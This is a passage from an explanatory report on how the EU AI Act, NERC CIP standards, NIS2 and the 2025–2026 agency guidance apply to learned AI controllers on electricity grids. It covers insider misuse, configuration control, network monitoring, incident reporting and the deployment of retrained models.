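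### Is an employee a "third party"?

The Act does not define "unauthorised third party". The term clearly covers an outsider with a stolen password, and almost certainly covers a former contractor such as Vitek Boden, who no longer had permission to control anything. It is less clear whether it covers a current employee, which matters because employees can misuse a controller without breaking in.

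| Person who raises a line limit from 300 to 320 megawatts | Unauthorised? | Third party? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen password | Yes | Yes |
| Former contractor | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Current contractor who exceeds the agreed work | Yes | Probably |
| Current employee who exceeds permission | Yes | Unclear |
| Current employee who may change limits but does so to cause harm | Not formally | Probably not |

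In ordinary legal usage, a third party is someone outside the relationship in question, which here is between the provider and the grid company. An employee normally acts for the company, so on this reading Article 15 covers attacks by outsiders, and the company has to control its own staff.

The broader reading is based on the clause's purpose. An overloaded line heats up the same way no matter who raised its limit, and an employee who exceeds their permission is acting without the company's authority. A court could therefore treat that employee as a third party for that action. It would still have to decide whether the employee had exploited a vulnerability. If the software let one engineer raise a limit without any check, the missing check might count as a vulnerability.

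Other parts of the Act reduce the importance of this question. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Osborne Clarke's text defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. It is easy to foresee an engineer raising a limit without permission on a cold evening. The clause on errors also mentions interaction with people. A provider that ignored insiders would therefore take a legal risk and leave the grid exposed under either reading. Requiring two people to approve a new limit, as described earlier, would address the problem whatever the court decided.

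### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to turn these general requirements into tests. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

These standards are late, and the European Union gave that delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities, as its reason for moving the high-risk duties to December 2027. It asked the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but did not make the new date depend on them. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which is a weaker obligation than setting a minimum score.

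Even if the standards for Article 15 arrived on time, they would probably explain how to choose and document a test without setting a maximum overload or a number of false readings that a controller must withstand, because they also have to suit products such as hiring software and medical devices. Grid operators and providers could agree on those figures, but they would need a shared set of simulated grids, faults and attacks. The simulated attacker would have to adapt to each controller, because a provider that knew a fixed list of attacks could train its controller to withstand only those.

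## Security rules and official guidance for grid operators

Article 15 of the AI Act will apply only to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027. Other rules are binding on grid companies whatever software they run, because these rules protect the control systems around the software. They include NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in North America, and a network code on cybersecurity and the NIS2 directive in the EU. Cybersecurity agencies have also published non-binding advice on AI.

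### Access and configuration changes in North America

NERC writes the CIP standards, and FERC decides whether they become binding in the United States. About 1,636 US organisations had to comply with them in April 2025, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). Each organisation classes its control systems as high, medium or low impact by the harm their failure could do to the grid. Federal law exempts local distribution facilities, so a learned controller that regulates voltage in one town would usually fall outside the standards. A controller in a large transmission control room would probably run on a high- or medium-impact system.

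The access standards require a company to authorise each person's access according to need and to end a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours. People who log in remotely to the more important systems must provide more than one proof of identity. The rules for low-impact systems have been lighter, but in March 2026 FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which requires companies to authenticate remote users of those systems too. FERC was concerned about a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems, similar to the one on the Polish wind and solar farms.

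CIP-010-4, the standard on configuration changes, comes closest to regulating a learned controller. The company must keep a record, called a baseline, of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches on its high- and medium-impact systems. It must authorise any change to this baseline and check that the change has not weakened security controls such as login rules. On high-impact systems, it must normally test the change first.

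Staff must also check high-impact systems for changes to their baseline at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones, according to slides by Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas. If an altered controller that makes a decision every five minutes were installed just after one check, it could make about 10,000 decisions before the next.

FERC approved a successor, CIP-010-5, as one of 11 revised standards in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The revised standards accommodate virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that share the same hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes the older standards as largely built around physical devices. Virtual machines can move between servers, so a fixed baseline suits them poorly, and CIP-010-5 allows other ways of managing changes.

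It is unclear when the standards become mandatory. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April 2028. But NERC's plan sets it as the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, which points to 1 July 2028. Companies can choose to comply as early as November 2026.

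### Exceptions for equipment that cannot comply

Under the present rules, a company whose equipment cannot meet a requirement must apply for an exception, giving a reason, a substitute protection and a plan for eventually ending the exception. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, told FERC that this process takes many steps. EEI, which represents investor-owned utilities, objected that companies must seek approval again whenever they add a device to an existing exception, even if the substitute protection stays the same. It argued that waiting for approval can delay security improvements.

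NERC proposed letting companies decide when a system cannot meet a requirement. FERC agreed that the approval process causes delay and dropped that process. But NERC's wording did not expressly require a substitute protection, and regulators would have learned of exceptions only through audits. FERC therefore ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make companies report each exception and its substitute protection, and send FERC a yearly summary.

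This compromise matters for AI because NERC's example of equipment that may qualify is a "black box" device with few settings, which could describe a sealed controller bought from an AI vendor. If the controller couldn't log security events, the company using it might claim an exception from the logging requirement and put a recorder beside it on the network. The company would report the exception to NERC, but nobody outside the company would have to assess the recorder before the controller went into service.

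### Monitoring inside the control network

The existing standards concentrate on the boundary of the control network, which FERC calls the electronic security perimeter. An intruder with a stolen login, or a contractor with genuine access, may move between computers inside it unnoticed. CIP-015-1 requires companies to monitor traffic inside the perimeter, evaluate unusual activity, keep the related data and protect it from deletion. It applies to all high-impact systems, and to medium-impact systems that computers outside the perimeter can reach.

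FERC also wanted monitoring outside the perimeter for systems that control or record logins and systems that control doors. It reasoned that an intruder who takes over a login system can enter the perimeter as a trusted user. Two of the three incidents in NERC's 2024 annual report were attempts to compromise login systems outside the perimeter.

Five trade associations opposed this extension. They said the industry lacked the money, equipment and staff for it. They also said different networks might need different monitoring tools, which would produce more false alarms and tire the people who read them. They wanted companies to start with the most critical networks, and NERC to study later whether more was needed. FERC replied that the associations had given no evidence that deployments would be inefficient and costly, and that the threat was already well documented. It said companies can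 limit false alarms by recording what normal traffic looks like and setting their own alert thresholds.

FERC's answer on false alarms is only partly convincing. As with the detectors for frequency control, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The associations' alternative had a worse flaw, because it would have left the login systems unmonitored until after the first standard was in operation.

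NERC asked for at least 12 months to write the extension, noting that it was already working on 82 other FERC directives. FERC gave it 12 months and said it would consider a request for more time. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that FERC has since approved the extension.

| Standard | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4 | Configuration changes | In force |
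| CIP-010-5 | The same, adapted to virtual machines | Approved; mandatory from 2028 |
| CIP-003-11 | Includes remote logins to low-impact systems | Approved |
| CIP-015-1 | Monitoring inside the perimeter | Approved; mandatory from October 2028 |
| CIP-015-2 | Monitoring of login and door systems | Approved, according to Dragos |

Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved* gives a compliance deadline of October 2028. Many companies will have two years longer, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*.

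Network monitoring could catch an intruder who sends a model file to the controller from an unfamiliar computer. It would be much less likely to catch an engineer who sends a harmful model from the usual workstation, because the traffic would look like that of any other update.

### The European network code and NIS2

Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, the network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, has been in force since June 2024. It covers companies whose failure could disturb the flow of electricity between countries, and classifies them by the damage a cyberattack on them could do. High-impact companies must apply minimum security controls, and critical-impact companies must add advanced ones. The detailed controls depend on risk assessments at European, regional, national and company level, so the duties take effect in stages.

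The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers many sectors besides energy and takes effect through each country's law. It requires energy companies to manage cyber risks through measures such as access control, backups, supplier checks and the secure development and maintenance of their systems. Management must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. NIS2 does not prescribe a test for grid controllers, which makes it easier to apply to new technology than the American baseline but leaves companies less certain whether they have done enough.

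Both the American and the European rules set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP-008 | An attack that compromised or disrupted an important system | One hour after the company determines this |
| EU network code | A cyberattack above a set level of seriousness | Four hours after the company knows it is reportable |
| NIS2 | Any significant incident | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72, final report a month after that |

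The reporting deadlines in the American rules and the network code start only when the company has recognised the attack. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant first blamed a contractor for the shutdown. A company that similarly failed to recognise an attack on a learned controller could leave it unreported for months without missing either deadline. NIS2 also covers serious accidents, so a company would have to report a major outage even if it did not yet know whether an intruder or a badly trained model had caused it.

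### Advice on AI from seven countries

On 3 December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance on AI in operational technology cited in earlier sections. It is voluntary. The NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, co-wrote the guidance and summarised its starting point as using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

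CISA and its partners want people to take part in critical decisions. If the AI only gives advice, the company can put the recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. If the AI changes control logic itself, the company should require a person to step in when, for example, a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. The 30-megawatt cap suggested earlier for changes to a plant's output would be one such threshold.

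The company should also define safe operating bounds for its devices. These limit harm and help show when a model has become less accurate or someone has interfered with it. The agencies suggest starting with fixed values and adding anomaly detection as staff gain experience. They also advise comparing the numbers of false alarms and real events, as the section on frequency control did.

Grid operators should log every input to and output from the AI controller with its time, under an identity that only the AI uses. These logs need little storage. A controller that takes 500 readings every five minutes receives 144,000 a day, or just over one megabyte at eight bytes each.

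The agencies' advice on data transfer is harder to apply to a controller. They prefer the control network to push data out to the AI system, using a one-way link if the data go to business networks, so that an intruder who takes over the AI has no permanent route back into the control network. This suits a program that forecasts demand or predicts transformer failures. A learned controller needs a return path to send setpoints, so protection depends on checking each command sent along that path.

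The guidance also recommends that companies set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. It doesn't give figures for these thresholds or explain how to hand over control without disturbing the grid. A company would have to work out the handover itself, along the lines of the Simplex design.

The agencies' firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. Most of the controllers described earlier are not language models. For AI in general, the agencies say only that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

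The agencies acknowledge that technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary office computing and that standards for operational technology are lacking. In the meantime, they point companies to general AI security documents from ETSI, a European standards body. Because the guidance includes no figures or standard test, two companies could both follow it and run controllers that differ greatly in safety.

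### The zero-trust guide of April 2026

Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. The organisation checks each request and plans as if an intruder had already got in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, explains how to do this where computers run physical equipment. The advice applies to any organisation with such equipment and is not specific to AI.

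Much of the guide covers cases where the usual security methods would do harm. An ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline, and a strict login rule could lock out an operator in an emergency. CISA and its partners therefore call emergency access "non-negotiable" and accept substitute protections for old equipment. They advise against connecting the login systems of the office and control networks, and recommend designing each part of the control network to keep working when cut off from the others.

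The guide's advice on changes is more demanding than the CIP baseline. Before any change, a review board should consider whether it is technically sound, whether the equipment can support it, and how it would affect safety, operations and maintenance. A manager then formally authorises it. Staff should make a full backup immediately before and immediately after the change. CISA and its partners accept that this process is almost always slower than updating office computers, and want a faster one ready for weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.

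### When a retrained model goes into service

Suppose a transmission company retrains its congestion controller because a new wind farm has changed the flows on its lines. Staff replace only the model file on a high-impact control system. The retraining is routine, and nobody has tampered with anything.

Under CIP-010-4, the requirements for changing a model file depend on whether the file is part of the baseline. A company that treats the file as custom software has to authorise the change, test it and update the baseline within 30 days, but arguably has to do none of this if it treats the file as data, like a new demand forecast. The standard was not written with trained models in mind, and either reading is possible. The table is based on the stricter reading, which treats the file as custom software.

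| Source | Test | Approval | Record | Notice to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4 | Security controls only | Yes | Yes | No |
| CIP-015-1, from 2028 | No | No | Unusual network traffic only | No |
| NIS2 and EU network code | No set test of the model | Largely up to the company | Largely up to the company | Only after an incident |
| December 2025 guidance (voluntary) | Yes, outside the live system first | People involved in critical decisions | All inputs and outputs | No |
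| April 2026 guide (voluntary) | Engineering and safety reviews | Yes, by a manager | Yes, with two backups | No |

Even on the stricter reading, the mandatory American test would not show whether the new model makes good decisions. It checks, for instance, that the update has not opened a network port or disabled a login rule, so a model that left the line in the earlier example at 308 megawatts instead of relieving it could pass. NERC's other standards set limits on grid performance, such as how long a region may stay out of balance, but a company breaks those only once the model is already causing trouble.

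The December 2025 guidance comes closest to requiring a useful test. It recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then trying the model on the live grid. It also calls for regular test attacks on the AI. The company would still have to choose which false readings to use and what counts as a pass.

If a vendor supplies the new model, the company depends on what the vendor discloses. CIP-010-4 requires the company to check, where it can, who supplied new software and that nobody altered it on the way, but this covers the model only if it counts as software. FERC has ordered NERC to propose stronger standards on suppliers within 18 months. The December 2025 guidance suggests contracts that require the vendor to disclose signs that its AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and that let the operator switch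 AI features off.

None of these rules requires the company to tell a regulator that it has retrained the controller. Requiring prior approval for every new version would repeat the problem utilities had with exceptions, since a company that retrained monthly would file 12 applications a year and might keep an outdated model to avoid them. The arrangement FERC chose for exceptions would fit better. NERC could state that a model file is part of the baseline, and require companies to test the model's decisions with true and false readings and report the results afterwards for any controller that commands power plants or switches lines. Advisory tools could follow the same steps voluntarily, because an operator still decides whether to act on their advice.
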